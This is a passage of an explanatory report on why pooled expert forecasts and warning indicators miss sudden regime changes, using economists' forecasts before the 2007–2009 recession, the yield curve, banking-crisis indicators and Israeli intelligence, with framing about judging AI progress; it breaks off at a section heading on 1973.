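# Why pooled expert judgment misses sudden regime changes, and what that means for AI warning signs

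## How expert judgment is pooled and what a regime change is

A pooled forecast is a single probability or number made from many people's judgments. Central banks average the answers of the economists they survey, and betting markets combine bettors' trades into a price. Intelligence agencies negotiate a text that all of them will sign. Pooling usually helps because individual mistakes partly cancel and different people know different things. It has a much weaker record when the process behind events changes and past frequencies and trends become misleading. This report calls any such change a regime change, not only the fall of a government. The weakness matters for artificial intelligence because companies and officials use expert panels, forecasting platforms and test results to judge how fast the technology is moving and when to act.

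### Five forecasts, many answers

Suppose five people estimate the chance that a war will start within a year at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%. The pooled forecast depends heavily on the rule used to combine these estimates.

| Rule | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle forecast | 10% |
| Mean | The sum divided by five | 23% |
| Average of log-odds | Turn each probability *p* into ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), average, turn back | 14% |
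| Mean weighted by track record | The 70% forecaster has the best record and counts four times | 41% |
| Mean weighted by track record | The 2% forecaster has the best record and counts four times | 15% |
| Extremized mean | Push the mean away from 50% | 9% |
| Market price | Each person will buy or sell one contract | 10% |
| Market price | The 70% forecaster will buy three contracts | 30% |
| Agreed official assessment | The drafters settle on "very unlikely" | roughly 14–29% |

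The simple rules differ most in how they treat outliers. If the most worried forecaster moves from 70% to 99%, the median stays at 10% while the mean rises to 29%. If the least worried forecaster moves from 2% to 0.2%, the mean hardly changes, but the average of log-odds drops from 14% to 9%, because the step from 2% to 0.2% is large on that scale.

Statisticians disagree about which behavior is right. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden describe averaging log-odds as in a certain sense the best choice for anyone scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain mean, using the example of two experts who answer 1% and 10%. Averaging log-odds gives 3.2%, but someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right should arrive at the mean, 5.5%. The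 choice matters for rare disasters because it determines how much one alarmed expert can move the pooled estimate.

Extremizing moves the pooled probability further from 50% than the members' average forecast. The argument for this is that each forecaster lacks some of what the others know and so stays too close to 50%. One common formula turns a pooled probability *p* into *p*²/(*p*² + (1−*p*)²), which lowers the 23% above to 9%. The correction suits a crowd whose members have different evidence. Teams of the best forecasters, who have already shared what they know, need little or no extremizing, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015).

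In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Observers read the price as a probability, so a price of $60 for a contract that pays $100 means about 60%. The price settles where purchases match sales, not at the average of the traders' estimates, so it depends on how much buyers and sellers will stake. With equal stakes, the five people above would trade at 10%, the same as the median. If the most worried of them will buy three contracts instead of one, the price must rise to 30% before sales match purchases.

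Official assessments pool expert judgment by negotiation. A US National Intelligence Estimate presents the joint view of all the relevant agencies and expresses likelihood in set phrases. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, count seven such phrases, evenly spaced from "remote" to "almost certainly", so each covers about 14 percentage points. A reader of "very unlikely" may never learn that one of the five contributors thought the chance was 70%, and that contributor may not have spoken up at all. In Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, a former British intelligence officer recalls that announcing a coming change risked offending the colleagues responsible for the earlier assessments, and that agreeing was safer.

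### Keeping score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated pool gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. A forecaster can be well calibrated just by repeating the base rate (how often an event has happened in comparable past cases). Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who announces a 10% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use that forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. Friedman and Zeckhauser, who use a version of this example, say such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

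The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Some researchers also add the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Under either version, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Scores on different kinds of question are not comparable, however. Nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on coin tosses, but a person who always gives one chance in 13 that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace will average about 0.07 with no more skill.

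The largest body of evidence on pooling comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, ran from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers competed to forecast geopolitical events using probabilities from volunteers. Over the same years, IARPA helped run a prediction market on the government's classified network. The market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

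The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best pooling methods beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%. Recruiting better forecasters, training them and letting them work together each added roughly 10%, and better statistics added another 35%. Each year the project also moved the 2% of forecasters with the best records into elite teams. These "superforecasters" kept their lead the following year, which luck alone would not explain.

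An experiment within the tournament shows how much each statistical step improved accuracy. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had 535 volunteers trade on 113 questions and state a probability with every order. On the 0-to-2 scale, the simple mean of the stated probabilities scored 0.283. Keeping only the most recent fifth of them improved the score to 0.249, adding weights for past accuracy improved it to 0.217, and extremizing improved it to 0.210. The market price scored 0.227, which was not reliably different from the best poll. Dropping stale forecasts helped about as much as favoring proven forecasters, and far more than extremizing. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar ranking from a larger experiment with 261 events, in which prices beat the simple mean of a poll, and team polls with full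 statistical treatment beat prices.

Outside government, the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) scored 508 people's predictions about 2022. The average of all the predictions did better than 84% of individuals, and the average of 12 superforecasters' predictions did better than 97%. Prediction markets beat all but two people, though contestants had five minutes per question and traders had no time limit.

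The tournament's most famous result is shakier. In 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. The study usually cited for this claim compared the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm with the analysts' classified market on 139 questions, and found the algorithm 34.7% more accurate. But the algorithm included forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and it pooled them differently from the analysts' market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives of the company Good Judgment, accept that no data compare superforecasters with analysts directly. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), written for the consultancy Arb Research, adds that the project's volunteers did about as well as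 the analysts when they also used a market, and that their plain average did notably worse. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how the forecasts were pooled.

It is also unclear whether the classified market was more accurate than ordinary written intelligence. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, asked five analysts to read reports and estimate the probability each one implied, and found that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalyzed the data and found that the forecasts the five analysts made on their own, before reading the reports, were as accurate as the market's. The reports also seemed more accurate when the analysts reading them were better forecasters, so the study may have measured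 the analysts' skill rather than the reports' accuracy.

None of this directly tests how pools handle a regime change. The questions in Dana and colleagues' experiment stayed open for 102 days on average, and most asked whether something new would happen by a set date. Usually it did not. In the first half of a question's life, events that the market gave a 41% to 50% chance happened only about a quarter of the time. The pool's forecasts therefore overstated the chance of change in ordinary conditions. Tuning a pooling method on such data will lower its estimates of that chance, which is the wrong correction just before a regime change.

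### A bad year and a broken trend

Economists distinguish two sorts of surprise. *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, a VoxEU essay on the failures of a standard kind of economic model, describes one as a random draw from a known distribution and the other as an unanticipated shift in the distribution itself.

An insurer whose storm claims average £10 million a year will sometimes pay out £25 million. If the storms come from the same climate and hit the same houses as before, the best forecast for next year is still £10 million, and doubling it after one bad winter would be a mistake. British productivity, by contrast, had grown along a fairly steady trend until 2008, and then that growth stopped. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, kept predicting a return to the old trend long afterward. A chart by the Economics Observatory shows its successive forecasts rising above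 the path productivity actually took.

A bad draw and a shift look much the same in the first year, so a forecaster can rarely tell from one observation which has occurred. Expecting a return to normal is sound only after a bad draw.

Some regime changes have precedents. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) surveys methods for studying breaks that come with recessions, financial panics and currency crises. Economies have gone into recession many times, so forecasters have a base rate for recessions even if they cannot predict when the next one will start. Wars fit the definition of a regime change less neatly, because often a government's intention changes and then troop movements that had led to nothing for years suddenly matter. No AI system has yet done most of the work of AI research, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate a base rate.

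### Warnings and misses

A forecast is a probability, while a warning is a signal tied to action. The classified market shows that forecasts can be made without being tied to action. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and analysts. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, and 56% pointed to a lack of interest in probability estimates among their intended users.

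Warning systems usually track an indicator, a quantity that tends to move before the event of concern. They trigger action when the indicator crosses a preset threshold, or tripwire. The hit rate is the share of events that the system flagged beforehand. The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods in which it gave an alarm. Lead time is the time between the warning and the event, and it has to exceed the time needed to act.

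The forecaster with the better accuracy score may not give the more useful warnings. Suppose there is one war in fifty years. Anna gives a 2% chance of war every year. Ben also gives 2% in most years, but he gives 50% in six of them, including the year of the war. Anna is the better forecaster by Brier score, with 0.020 to Ben's 0.030 on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better. But if the army mobilizes whenever the probability passes 40%, Ben's forecasts trigger mobilization in the war year and in five of the 49 quiet years, for a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of about 10%. Anna's forecasts never trigger it. Which forecaster a government should prefer depends on how the burden of mobilizing compares with the harm of entering a war unprepared.

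The usual indicators for AI are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that developers and outside testers use to score models. The models of most concern are frontier models, the most capable at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will take a specific step, such as tightening security or delaying a release.

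A pooled forecast of 30% is not in itself an error if the event happens, since three in ten such events should happen. The case for calling it a miss is much stronger if the probability was still low shortly before the event, when evidence of the change was already available. Forecasters can also miss by revising too slowly as evidence arrives, which Tetlock and colleagues describe as a bigger problem in the tournament than overreaction. They can also predict the event but misjudge its size, for instance by expecting a mild recession when a severe one is coming.

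Proving that forecasters revise their estimates too slowly is harder than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) tracked a forecast that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April 2022. The probability went from 69% to 14% in two weeks, dropping almost every day. If the drops were predictable, the forecasters were adjusting too slowly. But some of the decline would have happened even if they had adjusted promptly, because each day that Kyiv held out left less time for it to fall before the deadline.

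The choice of cases can mislead even more than the choice of test. Suppose a perfectly calibrated pool gives each of 500 events a 2% chance. About ten will happen, and a historian who studies only those ten will see a pool that seems to have failed every time. Friedman and Zeckhauser make this criticism of the congressional hearings on the Arab uprisings of 2011, which judged the agencies' work by one very hard prediction. The 2007–2009 recession, the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the Covid-19 pandemic are well known partly because they surprised so many people. Such cases can show how pools fail, but measuring how often they fail also requires counting the quiet years and the false alarms.

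Hindsight can also make forecasters who were right look more skilled than they were. Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, won the Astral Codex Ten contest after betting that others were underestimating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine and its effects on inflation and asset prices. He gambled deliberately, because finishing last was no worse than finishing second. Kupyn said afterward that those predictions would have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded.

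## Economists and financial indicators before the 2007–2009 recession

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization whose committee of economists dates US business cycles, puts the start of the recession in December 2007 and its end in June 2009. There were warning signs before it began. US house prices had been falling since 2006, and in August 2007 banks became reluctant to lend to one another. Several organizations polled economists throughout, so there is a detailed record of what they believed as a group as the evidence came in.

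### The consensus, month by month

The *Wall Street Journal* polled 50 to 60 business economists every month, asking them to forecast growth and estimate the chance of a recession within a year. The averages below come from Stekler and Talwar's *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession* (2011). A dash marks months for which the paper lists no forecast of growth in the last quarter of 2008.

| Survey | Chance of recession within a year | Forecast growth, last quarter of 2008 (annual rate) |
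|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | 23% | – |
| September 2007 | 36% | – |
| November 2007 | 34% | 2.8% |
| December 2007 (recession starts) | 38% | 2.7% |
| January 2008 | 42% | 2.5% |
| February 2008 | 49% | 2.4% |
| March 2008 | 65% | 2.0% |
| April 2008 | 71% | – |
| July 2008 | 63% | – |
| September 2008 | 60% | 0.6% |
| October 2008 | 89% | −1.2% |
| November 2008 | 96% | −3.0% |
| Outcome | | −6.3% |

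The odds rose after the credit scare of August 2007 and then stalled for three months. Other panels were just as calm. In September, members of the National Association for Business Economics (NABE) trimmed their forecast for 2008 growth from 3.1% to 2.8%, although over 60% named recession as the biggest risk, according to IndustryWeek's *Business economists see risks rising, believe US will avert recession*. At the end of November, 33 forecasters at a symposium of the Chicago Fed (2007) reached a consensus forecast of 2.5% for 2008 growth. They expected the housing slump to fade by itself, with home building shrinking by 15.9% in 2007 and then by only 4.0% in 2008.

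The headline numbers barely reflected the concerns of a worried minority of economists. Financial Planning's *Housing, credit markets to slow GDP growth to only 1.5% in 4Q07* reports that in November 2007, a fifth of NABE's panel put the risk of a 2008 recession at 50% or higher. The panel's growth forecast for the year stayed at 2.8%.

In February 2008, two months into the recession, 50 economists answered the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. They gave a 47% chance that output would fall in the current quarter and a 43% chance for the next, but they forecast growth in both, according to The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*. The bank concluded that they were not predicting a contraction. *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession* notes that Goldman Sachs and UBS thought one had already begun, as did nearly two thirds of the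 public in an Associated Press poll. Later that month, the National Association for Business Economics panel still forecast no recession for 2008. It expected interest rate cuts to bring growth back to nearly 3% by the second half of the year, according to Haver Analytics' *Economists Forecast No U.S. Recession in 2008* (2008).

The *Journal* panel recognized the recession in March 2008, three months after it began, if judged by the panel's stated probabilities, but only in October, ten months after it began, if judged by its average growth forecasts. The two dates can differ even if each economist's answers are consistent. An economist who sees a 40% chance of a 2% fall in output and a 60% chance of 3% growth will forecast 1% growth if asked for one number. In March, 28 of the economists expected output to fall in the current quarter, yet the panel's average forecast was 0.1% growth.

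Tax rebates helped lift output in the spring, and the economists gradually lowered their odds of a recession from 71% to 60%. In September only three of them expected output to fall in the quarter then ending. It did, and on September 15 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. By the October survey, 46 of the economists were forecasting a decline in the fourth quarter. The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession* reported in November that the Philadelphia Fed's panel had cut its forecast for that quarter from growth of 0.7% to a fall of 2.9%. The panel dated the start of the recession to April, four months late, but its estimate of 14 months correctly implied an end around June 2009.

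In *Finally, economists see recession*, a columnist for the liberal magazine The American Prospect called economists' recession forecasts a lagging indicator. The columnist pointed out that in December 2007 a panel of 44 economists had expected 1.9% growth in the first half of 2008.

Poor data explain part of the delay. Government statisticians first estimated growth at 1.0% in the first quarter of 2008 and 2.8% in the second, but by 2011 they had revised those figures to −0.7% and 0.6%. However, employers had been cutting jobs every month since December 2007, and the job figures came out within weeks. In NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), the committee described the output figures as ambiguous and said that all the other evidence pointed to a recession. The committee itself was slow to act. In NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement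 January 7, 2008* (2008), it still listed March 2001 as the latest peak, and it took almost a year to announce the new one.

Forecasters misjudged the size of the recession much more than its date. In October 2007 the New York Fed's staff forecast 2.6% growth for 2008. Forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, a calm period that economists call the Great Moderation, implied a 70% chance that growth would land between 1.3% and 3.9%. Output instead fell by 3.3%, according to the data available when Simon Potter, then a senior economist at the bank, reviewed the forecasts in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (2011). Potter considers unemployment a fairer test because statisticians hardly revise it. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, or more than six million people. If errors followed a bell curve with the Great Moderation's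 spread, that would be a six-standard-deviation event, which should practically never happen. More likely, the spread no longer applied. Until the autumn of 2008, the staff gave a recession this deep less than a 15% chance.

Potter blames several mistakes. The staff had found no convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, had paid little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, and had underestimated how much trouble in banks and in the wider economy would worsen each other. The Harvard economist Robert Barro showed them that they could have used information they already had. US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went on to suffer depressions. Once the staff's calculation included this, it put the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one at about 50%.

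The economists' disagreement rose half a year before their average growth forecast moved. The standard deviation of forecasts made a month before each quarter's end was 0.45 percentage points for the last quarter of 2007, 0.87 for the next quarter, and 1.56 by early 2009. Stekler and Talwar ask whether disagreement could serve as an indicator. On this evidence, it rose with the recession, not before it.

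### Recessions in 63 countries

In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied forecasts for years with and without recessions in 63 countries, 29 advanced and 34 emerging, from as early as 1992 up to 2014. The private forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a firm that averages economists' predictions for each country and publishes up to 24 successive forecasts of each year's growth. The official forecasts came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes them every April and October. The researchers defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell. By that definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years were recessions, a base rate of 12%.

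| Date of the private consensus | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False calls (of 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 (3%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| October of the year before | 14 (9%) | 18 (1.6%) |
| April of the year itself | 84 (55%) | 27 (2.3%) |
| October of the year itself | 118 (77%) | 33 (2.9%) |

In October of the recession year, the consensus forecast was still for growth in 35 of the 153 cases. Early forecasts were too high by almost six percentage points on average, and those made in April of the recession year were still too high by two points. None of the 70 recessions before 2008 had been forecast by the previous April. The five that were forecast by then all came in 2008 or later, when many countries were already in trouble.

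The researchers counted a recession as foreseen only if the average growth forecast was below zero. With a base rate of 12%, even an excellent forecaster would rarely predict negative growth 20 months ahead. Forecasters may therefore have seen some danger despite the 3% hit rate, but a reader waiting for the consensus to predict a recession would have had almost no lead time.

An and colleagues also found that forecasters revised too slowly, since one revision helped to predict the next. When the private consensus for a country fell by one point between October and the following April, it tended to fall by another 0.35 points by the next October. The IMF's figure was 0.21. In recession years the pattern was weaker, and the later revisions were about 1.6 points more negative than in other years. These larger cuts may partly show forecasters speeding up, but they also partly reflect bad news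 that nobody had when they made the earlier revisions, because the researchers identified the recession years in hindsight.

Private and official forecasts failed almost identically. In April of the year before, the IMF missed 147 recessions and the private consensus missed 148. The correlation between their errors exceeded 0.9, so the IMF's forecasts provided little independent check on private ones. Private forecasts were slightly more accurate in most countries, including 47 of the 63 at a range of 15 months, but the difference at that range was statistically significant in only 14.

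The researchers don't claim to know why. Forecasters may lack the information, may fear for their reputations if they predict a recession that never comes, or may be slow to change their minds. When the researchers left out recessions that followed currency or debt crises, the results did not change, so the problem is not confined to sudden financial shocks. Forecasters also missed booms, and in December of boom years their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low. Predicting a boom poses little risk to a forecaster's reputation, so reputation cannot be the whole explanation. Forecasters in both sectors also use similar models, which tend to predict a return to the usual growth rate, and averaging forecasts cannot remove an error they all share.

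### The yield curve

Some indicators pointed to trouble before 2008. In *Models only get you so far*, Potter refers to numerous signals that forecasters and policymakers had at the time. The best known is the yield curve, the pattern of interest rates on government debt from short-term to long-term.

Lenders usually want a higher rate for a ten-year loan than for a three-month one. The ten-year rate is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the decade, plus a premium for tying up their money. Suppose the three-month rate is 5%. If investors expect short-term rates to average 3.5% over the next ten years and want a premium of half a point, the ten-year rate will be 4%. The yield curve is "inverted" when long-term rates are below short-term rates, as they are here. This tends to happen late in an expansion, after the central bank has raised short-term rates to restrain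 inflation. The higher rates slow borrowing, and investors expect the central bank to cut them once the economy weakens. An inversion may also do some harm, because banks that borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term rates earn less on each new loan.

To turn the spread (the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate) into a probability, economists use a probit model, a formula fitted to past recessions. The New York Fed's long-published version is

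P(recession in 12 months) = Φ(−0.533 − 0.633 × spread),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A spread of 1.5 points gives 7%, a flat curve gives 30%, and an inversion of one point gives 54%.

The economists Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams tested a model of this kind against the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which since 1968 has asked its panel for the probability that output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Because both the model and the panel give probabilities, they can be compared without inferring recession forecasts from average growth. Rudebusch and Williams re-estimated the model for each quarter using only data available at the time, then scored both sets of forecasts. The professionals did better for the current quarter, as expected, since they follow each month's news. The one-variable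 model did better three and four quarters ahead. Rudebusch and Williams called this a puzzle because the yield curve was freely available to every forecaster.

Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, got the same result after adding the 2007–2009 recession, trying different start and end dates, and using other measures of output. FORRT's *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists a second successful replication by Coe and Vahey (2024), who found that a measure of financial conditions also did fairly well at the longer horizons.

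The yield curve inverted in the summer of 2006, more than a year before the recession. By early 2007 the New York Fed formula gave about a 40% chance of recession a year later, while the *Journal* panel's average was 23%. The formula's forecast was better, but it still put the chance of recession below 50%. Many experts also had a reason to discount the inversion. In March 2006 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had made the reasonable but misleading argument that the premium on long loans had become unusually small, so a flat curve no longer meant what it used to.

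### Currency and credit alarms

The yield curve does not indicate whether a recession will cause banks to fail, and bank failures made the 2007–2009 recession so deep. Economists had been building early-warning systems for financial crises since the 1990s, after crises in Latin America, Scandinavia and Asia.

Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart developed the signals approach using data from 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. They tracked about 15 monthly indicators, such as exports, share prices, bank deposits and the real exchange rate (the price of a country's currency adjusted for inflation at home and abroad). An indicator gives a signal when it moves into an extreme part of its past range in that country, such as the top 10% of values. For currency crises, a signal counts as good if a crisis follows within 24 months and as noise otherwise.

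A low threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms. Kaminsky and Reinhart chose the threshold that minimized the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate in quiet months divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal. For example, suppose an indicator has 240 months of data, 48 of which come shortly before a crisis. If it signals in 12 of those 48 months and in 10 of the other 192, the rates are 25% and about 5%, and the ratio is about 0.2. A signal then raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 20% (48 in 240) to 55% (12 in 22). An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless. Among the monthly indicators for banking crises, the real exchange rate had the lowest ratio and imports had the highest.

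A threshold chosen to fit past crises will perform well on them, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Hali Edison, an economist at the Federal Reserve, ran such a test in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that the system anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* sums up this later work: the signals beat guessing, but they gave many false alarms and could not predict when a crisis would come. They also could not have warned of the 2008 crisis where it began, because the United States was not among the 20 countries. In January 2008, Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared US house prices, share prices and foreign borrowing with those from 18 earlier banking crises in rich countries and found a close resemblance. The consensus forecast that month was for 2.5% growth by the end of the year.

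The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks, works with a slower indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap. The idea is that lending which grows much faster than the economy for years will end in losses. The calculation starts with everything that households and non-financial companies owe, as a percentage of GDP. Next comes a smooth trend, for which the BIS uses the Hodrick–Prescott filter. If *y* is the actual ratio and *τ* the trend, the filter picks the trend that minimizes

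Σ(*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]².

The first term penalizes distance between the trend and the data, and the second penalizes changes in the trend's slope. A larger *λ* gives a smoother trend. For ordinary business cycles, economists set *λ* at 1,600. The BIS assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long, which by a standard rule multiplies *λ* by 4⁴ and gives roughly 400,000. Each quarter's trend uses only data up to that quarter, because regulators would not have later data at the time. If credit stands at 150% of GDP and the trend at 135%, the gap is 15 points. Under international banking rules, regulators use a gap above 2 points as a guide for when to start requiring banks to hold extra capital, and the requirement reaches its maximum at 10 points.

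In a BIS test on 39 economies and 33 financial crises since 1970, described in the magazine *CFO*, counting credit from all lenders caught more of the crises than counting bank credit alone, with no more false alarms. In Britain before 2008, bank credit showed no large build-up because much of the lending came from investors who bought packaged loans, but total credit had been well above trend since the early 2000s. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crisis*, compared the gap between total credit and its trend with other indicators. They found that this gap and the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments, consistently did best.

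Most of this evidence dates from after 2008, when researchers already knew which crisis the indicator needed to signal. The BIS economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had proposed a version in 2002, but its later fine-tuning relied partly on hindsight. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, refitted the filter on almost 150 years of data from 15 countries. They found that the best value of the smoothing parameter *λ* was far lower than the official 400,000, so the trend should adjust to new data faster than the official one does. The 2008 crisis did not drive their result.

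The indicators have done worse in live use than in back-tests. *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a BIS analysis, marks a country red when an indicator passes the level that would have caught at least two thirds of past crises, and amber at a lower level that would have caught 90%. In June 2017 Canada, China and Hong Kong were red on both the credit gap and debt service, and Switzerland was red on the credit gap. None of the four had a systemic banking crisis within the three years the BIS allows, so by that standard all four alarms were false. On a generous reading, the indicators deserve some credit for trouble that followed: China took over a failing regional bank in 2019, its property developers began to default in 2021, and Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, mostly through its own scandals and losses.

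### People who warned

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, addressed the world's central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that financial firms were paying managers to take risks that earned steady profits but would occasionally cause enormous losses. Such losses might make banks distrust one another and stop lending to each other. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise largely misguided, and most of the room seemed to agree. Two years later the market for loans between banks froze much as Rajan had described.

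In his speech, Rajan described a weakness and a mechanism but gave no date or probability, so the warning can't be given a Brier score. He also called for changes in supervision and in bankers' pay that no official was under pressure to make while profits were rising. Central bankers could find the warning interesting without acting on it.

In September 2006, Nouriel Roubini of New York University told an audience at the IMF that a housing bust would drag the United States into recession. Potter concedes that Roubini judged the danger of a very bad outcome much better than the New York Fed's staff or most professional forecasters. Roubini's later record is more mixed. In September 2022, he predicted a long and ugly recession that would start by the end of that year and could last through 2023.

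### The recession that did not come

Like Roubini, many economists expected a recession in autumn 2022. Inflation had reached 9.1% in June, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the fastest pace in four decades. Past experience suggested that inflation would come down only if many people lost their jobs. Summers, who had dismissed Rajan's warning, said in June that bringing inflation down might take five years of unemployment above 5%. In October the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel put the chance of recession within a year at 63%, the same figure it had given in July 2008, when the country had already been in recession for seven months.

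The yield curve also pointed to a recession. The three-month rate rose above the ten-year rate in the autumn of 2022 and stayed there for about two years, one of the longest inversions on record. AIER, a free-market research institute, had described the curve's record since 1968 as perfect because it had inverted before all seven recessions and had never inverted without one following.

| | Before the 2007–2009 recession | 2022–2023 |
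|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* panel | 23% in early 2007, 38% as the recession began | 63% in October 2022 |
| New York Fed yield-curve formula, highest reading | About 40%, early 2007 | 71%, May 2023 |
| What followed | Deepest recession since the 1930s | Growth of 2.9% in 2023 and 2.8% in 2024 |

Unemployment stayed below 4% throughout 2023, while inflation fell to between 3% and 4%. The panel was slow to change its mind in this direction too. It still put the odds of a recession at 61% in April and did not lower them below 50% until October. An investor who sold American shares at the start of the year because of these forecasts would have missed a 24% rise in the S&P 500.

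Early GDP figures misled people again in 2022, in the opposite direction from 2008. They showed output falling in each of the first two quarters, and many commentators define a recession as two consecutive quarterly falls. Statisticians later revised the second fall to a small gain, and the NBER, which also looks at jobs and incomes, never declared a recession. Public opinion was also an unreliable guide. In 2008 most Americans correctly told pollsters that a recession was under way before economists would say so, but more than half also said the country was in recession in a Harris poll of May 2024, when it was not.

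The most likely explanation for the false alarm is that the yield curve inverts when investors expect interest rates to fall, whatever the reason. In earlier cycles the reason was usually a coming recession. In 2022 investors could expect lower rates simply because they expected inflation, much of it caused by the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, to fade. Many households had also fixed their mortgages at very low rates and still had savings from the pandemic, so higher rates hurt them less than usual. Campbell Harvey, whose 1986 doctoral thesis first linked the curve to recessions, said in January 2023 that the signal was probably false this time.

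This repeated Bernanke's 2006 argument that the curve had inverted but conditions had changed. The argument was wrong in 2006 and right in 2022, and nobody had a reliable way to tell which at the time. Rudebusch and Williams had faulted forecasters for giving the curve too little weight, but in 2022 the forecasters and the curve both pointed to a recession that did not come. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the forecasters were watching the same bond market and Federal Reserve that the curve reflects.

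The yield curve's record was not quite as good as it looked. AIER's count starts in 1968, just after a 1966 inversion that led to a slowdown but no recession. Another inversion in 2019 was followed by a recession in 2020, but the cause was a virus that bond traders could not have foreseen. Since the mid-1960s, eight of ten inversions have come before a recession, if the 2020 recession counts as a success. Seven successes in a row had made the indicator look infallible, but one that is right only 80% of the time would produce such a run about one time in five.

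Every US recession since 1969 has followed an inversion, so the curve's hit rate is still 100%, and the Croushore and Marsten result about earlier decades still holds. But after this failure, a new alarm deserves less confidence. The same is true of other US indicators that have given false alarms. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes an index of ten leading indicators that pointed to recession from 2022 until early 2024. The Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, also gave an alarm in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. It triggers when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The rule had worked in every recession since 1970, though Sahm cautioned at the time of the 2024 alarm that a surge of new workers might be distorting it.

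Forecasters worried about a recession again in April 2025, when new US tariffs led the *Journal*'s panel to raise its odds of one from 22% to 45%. The economy kept growing, and as of late 2026 the NBER has identified no recession since the one that followed the February 2020 peak.

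## Israeli intelligence before the wars of October 1973 and October 2023

The surveys of economists at least recorded the worried minority's views, but ministers who receive an intelligence assessment usually see only its conclusion. Israeli ministers twice relied on assessments that war was unlikely while lower-ranking officers had evidence of the coming attack. On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people.

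### The case for expecting no war in 1973

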